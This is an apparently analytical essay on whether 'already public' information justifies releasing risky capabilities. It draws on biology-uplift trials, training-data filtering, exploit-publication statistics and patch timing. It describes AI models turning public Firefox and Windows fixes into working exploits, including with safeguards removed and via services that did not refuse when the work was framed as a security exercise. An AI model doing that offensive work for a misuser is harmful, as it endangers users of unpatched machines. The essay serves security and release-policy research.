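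This effect is much smaller than the one models have on written and coding problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on such problems from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory result supports a developer's claim that a model adds little, but for a different reason than usual. Few people completed the core tasks with or without a model, so the public information was not enough either. If practical work is the obstacle, a release may be fairly harmless for now but could become dangerous once models get better at guiding that work or machines start doing it.

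More recent models seem to narrow the gap between generalists and specialists. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using Mythos 5 and asked them to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. All the teams had the model and none did laboratory work, so the exercises don't measure how much the model helps beyond what the internet already offers. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, which is consistent with the novices' trouble in the laboratory.

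### What a null result leaves open

Hong and colleagues' main result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the rate of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

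The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The trial still makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models made novices many times more successful at this kind of work, but it does not rule out a 40% increase. If that increase applied to a whole attack, it would raise the expected harm in the formula above by 40%, even if no more people tried.

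A trial with eight people can rule out almost nothing. If one of four people succeeds with the internet and two of four succeed with a model, the success rate doubles, but the difference is only one person. RAND's trial had the same weakness.

A bigger trial would still leave some gaps. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the novices' success overstates what they could do alone. On the other hand, participants could work only in scheduled sessions, and the models are now more than a year old. An average over ordinary students is also a poor guide to what a rare person with unusual talent or persistence could do, and such people matter most if only a few people ever try. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The UK AI Security Institute said its own studies showed that novices can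 succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but that statement alone is not enough to tell how many would have succeeded using only the internet.

### Search engines, older models or open weights

"The internet" is also becoming harder to define as a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that members of a control group may use a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, and only 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional use. This kept the control group largely free of AI, but the trial, like Anterola and colleagues' estimate, measures the effect of AI as a whole rather than the effect of adding one more model.

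Public information and working ability can differ a lot. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had raised scores 1.53 times on the same grading scheme, so Opus 4's advantage is about 1.65 when measured against that model, and 1.5 against Sonnet 4. Because of this baseline drift, a rival that released a model exactly as good as Opus 4 could report a ratio of 1, meaning no advantage, although the model's users would still write far better plans than people with only a search engine.

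Anthropic measures risk against the tools that were available in 2023, so the baseline doesn't drift as new models come out. A fixed date stops a company from excusing each model by comparing it with the last one, but it also attributes to a new model help that people could already get elsewhere. Someone deciding on a release needs to know both the total increase in risk since 2023 and how much the new model would add to what is already available.

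Older models are a fair baseline only if misusers can get them in the form that the researchers tested. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trials, while the public versions of Sonnet and Opus refuse much of this work. With open weights, misusers can remove the safeguards themselves, so the most relevant control for a new open release would be a group with access to the internet and the best open-weight models already available. None of these trials reports results for such a group. OpenAI did compare its open-weight gpt-oss with existing open models through malicious fine-tuning (training a model to find out how dangerous a misuser could make it), but this tested only the models, not people using them.

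### Taking the information out of the model

A developer can also try to make the weights less useful for misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data, as Greenblatt recommends. Public availability is then an objection to this safeguard, because anyone who downloads the weights can get the removed material from public databases and train the model on it.

There is some evidence that further training can partly restore abilities that developers tried to keep out of models trained on genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, an open model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on a small set of the missing sequences, and it became better at predicting others it had not seen. On one test relevant to misuse, however, the retrained model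 scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Filtering has worked better in models trained on text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models performed much worse on that subject and no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Restoring the knowledge therefore takes a good deal of data and work, which would deter some of the people who could easily download a model that already had it.

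But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects least against a user who can find the right documents and only needs help assembling them. It may protect more against one who doesn't know what to look for, or who relies on the model to notice mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues tested fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and did not test people using them. Giving one group a filtered model with internet access and another group an unfiltered one would show how much of the protection remains.

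## What attackers do when exploit code is published

The biology trials could not show how many people would try to misuse a tool. Software security has better records of how many people use a published item for harm and how soon, because sensors on millions of machines detect which flaws attackers use.

These records can be used to test a simple form of the "already public" argument. A researcher who publishes exploit code for a publicly known flaw can argue that any competent attacker could have written it anyway. If that is right, publishing the code should hardly change how many attacks follow or when they happen.

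### When exploit code appears

Most software flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and found public exploits for 3,164 of them, about 4%. For those flaws, the median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits appeared very late. Some types of flaw were much more likely than others to get exploit code, while a high severity score increased the likelihood only slightly.

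Other counts give quite different shares. The first report in the *Prioritization to Prediction* series, from the data research firm Cyentia Institute, put the share of flaws with exploit code at 23%. A later volume found 6.5% for flaws published since 2017, partly because many more organisations were adding entries to the list. Flashpoint, the security company that publishes the *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), found 19% for the first half of 2026, using its own collection of flaws.

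The timing also depends on where the count starts, because a flaw can be widely known before it has an official CVE entry. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* gives a median of three days from a flaw's CVE entry to a working exploit. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 80% of public exploits came out before the CVE entry, by an average of 23 days.

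Many public exploits may not work. The security company VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws from 2025 and linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-written code, some of which was broken or misleading. Anyone who defends a release by pointing to an existing exploit should first check that the exploit works.

### How widely attackers use it

The most detailed studies of how attackers use published exploit code are two reports that the Cyentia Institute produced on commission for Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) examined the 473 flaws, out of more than 18,000 published in 2019, for which security sensors or other sources had recorded attacks. Most were rarely attacked. For three quarters of them, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected any attempt at exploitation,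 while for about 6%, attempts reached at least one organisation in 100. When exploit code was published before the software maker released a patch, attacks ran an average of 47 days earlier.

A year later, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* put this shift at 98 days. It covered nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and followed attacks for two years, compared with about 15 months in volume 6. The 98 days is the average distance between two curves, each showing how attacks built up after the patch. The curves move further apart over time, so a longer period gives a larger average. The Cyentia Institute's own summary incorrectly describes the figure as the difference in timing between two first attacks.

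The average lead depends on how much of the attack activity a study covers. Suppose that when code comes first, attackers reach the 20% mark of their attacks 30 days sooner, the 40% mark 60 days sooner, and the 60% mark 120 days sooner. A study that stopped at the 40% mark would average the first two leads and report 45 days. One that continued to 60% would report 70 days, though the attackers had behaved identically. So neither 47 nor 98 days is a fixed head start that a researcher could use to calculate harm.

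Volume 7 also compared attacked flaws with and without public exploit code. Those with code, about a third of the total, had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, those with public code had nearly 30 times as much activity.

Among all the flaws, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had recorded attacks and 1.3% had both. So about 20% of the flaws with public code had recorded attacks, compared with 2.6% of those without, a ratio of nearly eight. But publishing an exploit often has no visible effect, since four fifths of the flaws with public code had no recorded attacks. Attackers also often do without published exploits, since about two thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code.

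### When a few attackers already have the flaw

Some attackers discover a flaw long before anyone discloses it. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for such cases in records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They started with malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched older records for each file's first appearance. They counted a zero-day attack if a file had reached a computer before the flaw it exploited was disclosed.

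Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously reported being used in zero-day attacks. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, but mostly sparingly, with 15 of the 18 affecting fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of as much as 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras acknowledge that attackers may have inflated the count by repackaging the same exploit in many slightly different files, but they doubt that this explains such a large rise. They think other malware writers copied exploits that had already been shown to work.

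The 100,000-fold figure is the extreme case, and secrecy did not always keep attacks small. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. Still, when a developer calls something available, the study is a good reason to ask who has it, because these flaws were available to someone for most of a year and most attackers evidently did not have them.

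In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that researchers had disclosed to everyone at once with flaws that researchers had first reported privately. Immediate disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. This doesn't contradict Bilge and Dumitras, who compared the same flaws before and after they became public, rather than two ways of disclosing them.

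The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come earlier, when fewer people have installed a fix. But in 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks on immediately disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Writing for the LSE Business Review, they infer that publicity hurried defenders as well as attackers, and they do not conclude that researchers should keep flaws private for longer. They also found that immediate disclosure sped up attacks more when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff.

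### The attacker who avoids work

Attackers ignore so many public exploits partly because switching to a new one costs effort. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, describe a mass attacker who can keep using an old exploit or pay to develop one for a new flaw. The old exploit gradually loses value as users install patches and security products learn to recognise it. If there are *N* machines, a fraction *θ* of them has the flaw, and protection arrives at a rate *λ*, the number still open to attack after time *t* is

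*N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*)

Allodi and colleagues model an attacker who develops a new exploit only when the extra victims are worth more than the work. They therefore predict that mass attackers will favour flaws that are easy to exploit, use only one flaw for each version of a program, and be slow to add new ones. They checked these predictions against Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. When attackers hit the same software on a machine twice, the second attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a different one, unless more than two years had passed. Attackers took three or four years to replace their exploits completely.

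Published exploit code makes it cheaper for attackers to switch to a new exploit. Suppose an attacker uses one exploit at a time and earns $1 from each machine. The old exploit could reach 200,000 machines at first, and users protect half of the remaining ones every six months. After six months it reaches 100,000, while an exploit for a new flaw would reach 200,000, so switching would earn the attacker an extra $100,000 before development costs. If the attacker knows about the new flaw but would have to spend $150,000 developing an exploit for it, they will keep the old one for at least another six months. If they can adapt published code for $20,000, they will switch now.

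The same reasoning sometimes supports publishing. An attacker whose old exploit still works well gains little from another, even a free one. And if AI tools make exploits easy to write, published code will save attackers less work than it used to. But the model applies to people who attack huge numbers of machines indiscriminately. A spy targeting one particular network can't switch to a different victim when the old exploit stops working there.

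### How soon attacks come now

Three widely quoted sources from 2026 describe exploitation as fast or growing, but they count different events. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses VulnCheck's records of the first public evidence that anyone has attacked a flaw, which VulnCheck collects from dozens of organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations of intrusions by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Verizon's annual study covers data breaches and security incidents, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* report its main results. Cyentia's older figures use yet another definition.

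| Source | What counts as exploitation | When the clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, in Garrity | First public evidence of an attack | Publication of the CVE entry | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | Attacks seen in investigations of intrusions | Release of the patch | Mean of about −7 days in 2025 |
| Verizon, in Infosecurity Magazine | A breach that began with a software flaw | No clock | 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier |
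| Cyentia Institute, volume 6 | Any detected attempt, even a failed one | Release of the patch | First attempt within a month for 44% of attacked flaws from 2019 |

The −7 days means that attacks began a week before the patch on average. A mean can't establish Kutscher's conclusion that attackers are "routinely" ahead of the patch. If attackers exploit three flaws 10, 20 and 30 days after their patches and a fourth 100 days before, the mean is −10 days, but the median is 15 days and three of the four attacks came after the patch.

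VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 29% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025, about 256 of 884, on or before the day of the CVE entry. But *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days in use that year. Part of the difference comes from the date of the CVE entry. Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws had appeared in public advisories, and attackers had used them, before their CVE entries were published. Those flaws were already public, so calling them zero-days would exaggerate how often attackers act without public information.

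In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 23%. New CVE entries rose 45% from the previous six months, but attackers still used only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws found with AI and could confirm attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. This is consistent with attackers picking a few convenient flaws and leaving the rest. However, attacks often come to light months later, so the counts for 2026 will rise.

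### Does publishing the code cause the attacks?

None of these figures shows what would have happened to the same flaws without public code. The Cyentia Institute claimed in volume 7 to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98-day shift. That claim is too strong, and the fifteenfold difference in activity is even harder to interpret.

A flaw that is easy to use and gives control of many machines attracts both researchers who want to demonstrate it and criminals who want to profit from it, so some of the fifteenfold difference would exist even if nobody read the published code. Cyentia Institute analysts tried to make the comparison fairer by looking only at flaws that allow remote commands, and the ratio rose to nearly 30. But flaws within that group also differ in how attractive they are.

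Comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after exploit code is published avoids much of this problem. The Cyentia Institute's first report found that detected attacks jumped fivefold when exploit code came out. A flaw's popularity and difficulty don't change overnight, so they can't easily explain a sudden jump. But better detection can explain it. Security companies use published code to write signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise attacks, and a new signature may reveal attacks that were already happening.

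Cyentia tested whether new signatures exposing old attacks could explain the 98-day shift in volume 7. If so, detections should have surged as soon as companies installed the signatures. For 17% of flaws, the first detection came on the first day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all attack activity. Signatures also came later when exploit code preceded the patch. These are fairly good reasons to doubt that detection explains the shift. They are weaker support for the fifteenfold figure, because a flaw with no public code may never get a good signature, and attacks on it may go uncounted for years.

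The choice of starting date also affects the shift. Cyentia measured attacks from the date of the patch and sorted flaws by whether code came before or after that date, so flaws with late patches tend to fall into the code-first group. For example, two flaws might become public on the same day, with code published for each on day 10 and attacks beginning on day 60. If one maker releases a patch on day 0 and the other on day 50, the attacks come 60 days after the first patch but only 10 days after the second. The code-first flaw then seems to be attacked 50 days sooner, even though attacks on both flaws began on the same day. Cyentia tested three explanations, but not this one.

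An attack can also lead to published exploit code, when a researcher studies an attack in progress and publishes an exploit for the flaw. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) provide the best evidence on this in *The CVE Wayback Machine*. They ran a changing set of about 300 cloud servers for two years, recorded the traffic strangers sent to them, and found attempts to exploit 63 newly published flaws. They applied attack-detection signatures to the recordings afterwards, so they could see attacks from before a signature existed.

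Public exploit information came before the first attack for only 39% of those flaws. The Cyentia Institute put the figure at about 70% in volume 6, using different sensors and a different set of flaws. If Pauley and colleagues' figure is more accurate, published code often can't have caused the first attack. It may still have caused many of the later ones, since people who can't write an exploit would attack only after someone else published one.

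Cyentia acknowledges that some of the attacks it detects are security tests, in which organisations pay professionals to attack their systems. These testers also use public exploit code, so publishing it may increase recorded attacks without increasing crime.

Kenna's role is another reason for caution. It funded the research and supplied much of the data, and because it sold advice on which flaws to fix first, it benefited from evidence that public code signals danger. But that advice requires only a correlation between public code and attacks, which the data support well. Volume 6 also listed explanations that would weaken its headline finding, and Kenna Security's press release for it, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), repeated the warning that code might speed up detection rather than attacks.

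Publishing exploit code could matter even if it causes only a small part of the sixfold difference in Volume 7. Suppose attackers would target 100 organisations through a public flaw if nobody published code. The sixfold ratio would imply 600 with code, or 500 more. If publication caused only a tenth of that difference, and the rest came from which flaws get published code and from better detection, attackers would still target 50 more organisations, an increase of half. The true fraction is unknown, but it would have to be close to zero for the "already public" argument to hold.

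### A study that could separate the effects

A convincing experiment would start with several hundred flaws that already have patches and for which researchers have written exploits they plan to publish. The organisers would randomly choose which exploits come out immediately and which come out 60 days later, and nobody would have to publish sooner than planned. Randomising would make the two groups of flaws about equal in how attractive they are to attackers and how quickly they get patched.

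The organisers would also need to detect attacks equally well in both groups. They could write signatures from their private copies of the code, record all traffic at the same sensors, and search the recordings later, as Pauley and colleagues did. They should exclude known testers, look for traces of the published code in each attack, and check how many attacks succeed. The difference between the groups in the first 60 days would be the effect of publication. If the delayed group later caught up, publication would have changed only the timing of attacks, much as Mitra and Ransbotham found for disclosure.

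Such an experiment would have to be large. If attackers used 20% of the flaws with code, as in volume 7, they would use about 40 in a trial with 200 flaws. If attacks on 6% of those 40 spread widely, as in volume 6, that would be only two or three flaws, and chance could put them all in the same group.

Changes in disclosure policy offer an easier but less reliable test. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, began giving users an extra 30 days to install patches before it published full details. Researchers could compare attacks on the flaws it found before and after the change, and use flaws found by other teams to account for general trends. An older study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, looked separately at the effects of disclosing a flaw and of releasing a patch. Researchers would need to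 treat the publication of working code as a third event, and to separate code that only demonstrates a flaw from finished tools, which Cyentia's figures combine.

### The dispute over public attack tools

Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, often use frameworks such as Metasploit, which collect exploits and make them easier to run. Anyone else can use these frameworks too. Pauley and colleagues note that public exploit databases can help adversaries who use tools such as Metasploit. The Cyentia Institute observes that published code ends up in both legitimate and malicious hacking tools, which makes attacks easier to carry out at scale. Neither source measures how many criminals depend on the public tools. Sensors are a poor source for that number because a criminal and a tester using the same tool can look alike.

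Criminals have an equivalent market. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that exploit writers rent their work to other attackers, and that a typical criminal toolkit contains at most ten or twelve exploits. This may help explain why a few flaws account for so many attacks. A toolkit's maker chooses which exploits reach every customer, including those who could never have written them, and the exploits left out may reach hardly anyone.

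Defenders reply that they need the same tools. A company has to attempt a break-in to learn whether an intruder could get in, and a small company can't afford to develop its own exploits. Security vendors can also build signatures from published code, as Infosecurity Magazine pointed out when volume 6 appeared. Some software makers ignore private reports, and publication may then be the only way to warn users and force the maker to act.

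Withholding tools would also do little against the most capable criminals. About a third of the flaws that ransomware groups used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, according to VulnCheck. Those groups had their own code or bought it privately. Removing public tools would mainly affect less skilled attackers and the defenders who rely on the tools, and nobody has measured whether the attackers or the defenders would lose more.

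Cyentia's data count against some claims made by defenders of publication. When code came out before a patch, companies took about ten days longer on average to fix the flaw, and signatures arrived later. Ed Bellis, Kenna's technology chief, took the slower repairs as a sign that public exploits motivate people less than their supporters think. But researchers may publish early because a software maker is slow or uncooperative, and that maker's customers would probably have waited longer anyway. This selection of flaws weakens both the rebuttal and the case against publication.

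Both sides could accept some alternatives to simply publishing or withholding exploit code. Cyentia recommends leaving more time between the patch and the exploit, so that most users have a chance to protect themselves before testers get the code. Pauley and colleagues suggest privately notifying the makers of intrusion-detection products about a flaw. Only 8 of the 63 flaws they studied had a detection signature before the public announcement, and affiliates of the signature maker had found 5 of those 8. They estimated that earlier notice would have raised the share of flaws with protection in place before the first attack from about 55% to 65%. Private notice would give defenders one of the main benefits of published code without giving the code to attackers, though a company's own testers would still have to wait for it.

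## How quickly defenders patch, and how quickly AI turns patches into exploits

The damage from published exploit code depends on how fast the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) writes a fix and how fast users install it. Publicity seems to make vendors write fixes faster, but there is much less evidence that it makes users install them faster.

### Whether disclosure hurries vendors

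In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

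The threat of disclosure may also make vendors respond faster. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, which Arora and colleagues attribute to its contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis. CERT/CC also gave vendors a deadline, normally 45 days, after which it would publish the flaw whether or not they had a fix, and this could explain part of the difference.

Rivals can create a similar threat by patching a shared flaw first. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that when several vendors share a flaw, the number of other vendors affects how long each one takes to patch, even if they sell in different markets. A likely reason is that the first patch reveals the flaw in everyone else's product. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of patching on users' computers, covered 80 flaws in code shared by two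 applications. The two patches came a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118. During that gap, the flaw is in effect disclosed, but people using the slower application have no fix.

Whether it is worth disclosing a flaw immediately to get a fix 29 days sooner depends on whether attackers already know about it. Suppose a vendor would take 90 days to fix a flaw that a researcher reported privately, and immediate disclosure cuts this to 61. Attackers who already knew about the flaw would have 29 fewer days to exploit it, but those who learned of it from the disclosure would have 61 days before a fix was available. Setting a deadline for disclosure puts some of the same pressure on the vendor, and it doesn't reveal the flaw before there is a fix as long as the vendor meets the deadline.

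These estimates are two decades old and concern the disclosure of flaws, not the publication of exploit code. They are a good argument for disclosing a flaw publicly when a vendor ignores a report, but they don't show that the researcher also has to publish a working attack.

### How long users take

The Cyentia Institute's volume 7 drew on scans from nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines and other assets. Organisations took a mean of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. They took 112 and 97 days respectively to fix half of the cases. The time to fix half is more reliable than the mean because many flaws were still open when the period ended. Cyentia could therefore only approximate the mean, and the approximation probably leaves out many of the slowest repairs.

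The result doesn't show whether early exploit code makes vendors release patches faster, although Cyentia took it as evidence against that claim. Cyentia measured the time from a flaw's CVE entry to a customer's fix, which combines the vendor's delay with the customer's. Vendors could have released patches faster, as Arora and colleagues found, while their customers took longer to apply them.

How quickly organisations patched depended far more on the software than on whether the exploit or the patch came first. They fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took 187 days for products from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP's business software. Even so, a quarter of the flaws in Google's products were still open after five months, and a quarter of those in Microsoft's after six.

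Attack rates varied much less between vendors than repair rates did. Cyentia attributes Google's and Microsoft's speed to frequent automatic updates and well-practised disclosure programmes. It calculates that repairs to their products stayed ahead of attacks throughout the two years it studied, meaning that organisations had completed a larger share of their repairs than attackers had of their attacks. For Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, and the website software WordPress, repairs were ahead for only 3 of the 24 months. This measure is useful for comparing vendors, but it is a poor guide to the number of victims, since a few unpatched machines can matter more than thousands of patched ones.

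The organisations in this study were Kenna Security's customers, so those without its advice may well patch more slowly. *The Attack of the Clones* found that when an exploit came out, users had typically patched no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers. Security analysts patched their computers faster, and automatic updates also sped up patching.

### How a fix gives away the flaw

The patch gap for Firefox has two parts. Firefox is open source, so a fix usually appears in the public code some time before Mozilla ships the version that contains it. Users then have to install that version. With closed software such as Windows, the gap normally starts when the vendor ships the patch.

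In both parts, an attacker with enough skill can compare the old software with the new and work out from the changes how to trigger the flaw. Vendors often reveal more than this. A public notice may name the type of flaw, and the test that programmers usually add to make sure the flaw doesn't come back can show exactly how to trigger it.

Turning a patch into an exploit used to take experts a long time. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Mandiant looked at 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. Most users of well-run software could update in that time, so publishing a fix was less risky than it seemed.

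Mozilla also relied on its fixes being hard to spot. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German trade report, Mozilla's programmers describe security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements. Each fix is also one of many changes, with 167 security patches in Firefox 159 alone (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

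### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of this expert work a language model could do. They started with 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programs embedded in web pages. They picked Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It updates itself, and the median wait between a public fix and its release was only 19 days. If attackers can write exploits within Firefox's patch gap, they can do so within most others.

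Each model received one fix at a time, along with the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the software from before and after the fix. It did not receive Mozilla's accompanying test and had no internet access. The first task was to write a proof of concept that crashed the old version but not the new one, which ruled out crashes from other mistakes. The second was to write a full exploit, which had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach.

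Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 of the 18 patches, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It turned eight into full exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. The first exploit would have been ready 18 days before Mozilla released the patched version. Opus 4.8, which was available to the public, produced 11 proofs of concept but only two exploits. Mythos was also more reliable, producing a proof of concept in all 50 attempts for seven of the flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8.

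Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The models had to work from the compiled program, which lacks the names and structure that help a reader. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, all newer than the models' training data. Mythos crashed the system through 18 of them and was the only model to build full exploits. It built eight, each of which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

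Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos produced a proof of concept for 13 of those. Companies that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait are relying on a judgement about how much effort a human attacker would make.

The exploits in both tests fall well short of a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine running by itself, so an attacker would still have to break out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic had switched off its safeguards, and in June only vetted organisations could use Mythos.

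Xiao and colleagues also overstate their results when they write that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into exploits in "a single afternoon" for a few thousand dollars. Mythos needed about 12 hours for its eight Firefox exploits and $15,700 for its eight Windows ones, and it failed on more than half of the patches in each set. That is still far less than a month or more of expert work.

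### Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

Four months later, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tried something closer to a complete attack in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*. They gave GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, a current version of Firefox and everything public on the day that version came out. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything.

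The researchers gave the model less help than Anthropic did, because they didn't tell it which changes were security fixes. KIberblick reports that they told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version, and that it identified the relevant ones and chose which flaws to combine. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed.

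The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic offline test environment and running early trials. Someone starting from nothing would have to do at least some of this, so a first attack would cost more than $1,000. The figure is a reasonable estimate for later attacks, and for anyone who gets a finished setup from somebody else.

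Public fixes alone were not enough for the most recent versions. A published fix gave the model partial control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file. To get past them, the model used a second, unpublished flaw, which, according to KIberblick, it found again by itself in every attempt. The result therefore partly reflects the model's ability to find zero-days, not its ability to read patches. The six successes are also not independent, because the versions came out within six weeks of each other and the attacks on the latest ones all relied on the same unpublished flaw.

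Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but they had not shown whether GLM-5.3 could still break the new version. The same approach failed against Chrome after they spent roughly another $100,000. They don't treat that failure as good evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

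| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel | Whole Firefox browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Xiao and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Ament and colleagues |
| Model | Mythos Preview (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) |
| Starting point | One known security fix at a time | Compiled files from before and after the patch, and Microsoft's notice | Public code with security fixes unlabelled |
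| Successes | 8 of 18 patches | 8 of 21 patches | 6 of 6 versions |
| Cost per success | No figure given | About $2,000 | About $1,000, after more than $100,000 of research |
| What an attacker would still need | A way out of the sandbox, and victims | A way to run programs on the machine | Visitors to the web page |

Neither experiment included people doing the same task without a model, so the comparison with human attackers relies on past cases like WannaCry. Those cases show when attacks happened, but not how much work they took. Some attackers may have had an exploit ready for weeks before anyone noticed.

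### The same patch at a lower price

Every fix in these experiments was already public, and anyone with the skill could have studied it. The models lowered the cost of turning it into an exploit. To see how much difference this can make, suppose a vendor patches a flaw that affects a million machines, and every two weeks users update half of the machines that are still vulnerable. An expert would need four weeks and $40,000 to turn the patch into an exploit, and by then 250,000 machines would still be vulnerable. If each is worth 10 cents to the attacker, the exploit would bring in only $25,000, so nobody would build it.

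Now suppose a model can build the exploit in two days for $1,000. About 906,000 machines would still be unpatched by then, worth roughly $90,600 to the attacker. To get that number back down to 250,000 in two days, users would have to update 14 times as fast, halving the number of unpatched machines every day. The attack would still be profitable, because those 250,000 machines would be worth $25,000, far more than the $1,000 spent on the exploit.

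This is a serious problem for a developer who defends releasing a model on the ground that the information it works from is already public. That information may have been nearly useless to most attackers. A model that makes it usable raises the risk from every fix that people have yet to install, including old fixes for machines that nobody maintains. Open weights add to the problem because no provider can cut off an abuser. In Epoch AI's tests, the researchers described their work as a security exercise, and none of the services they used to run GLM-5.3, including Z.AI's own, refused or stopped it.

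The same results strengthen the case for publishing exploit code for a flaw that already has a patch. If any attacker can have a model build an exploit for $1,000, a published one saves them at most about that much. It saves them more where models still fail, as with Chrome, so a researcher who wants to publish would have to show that a model can build that particular exploit.

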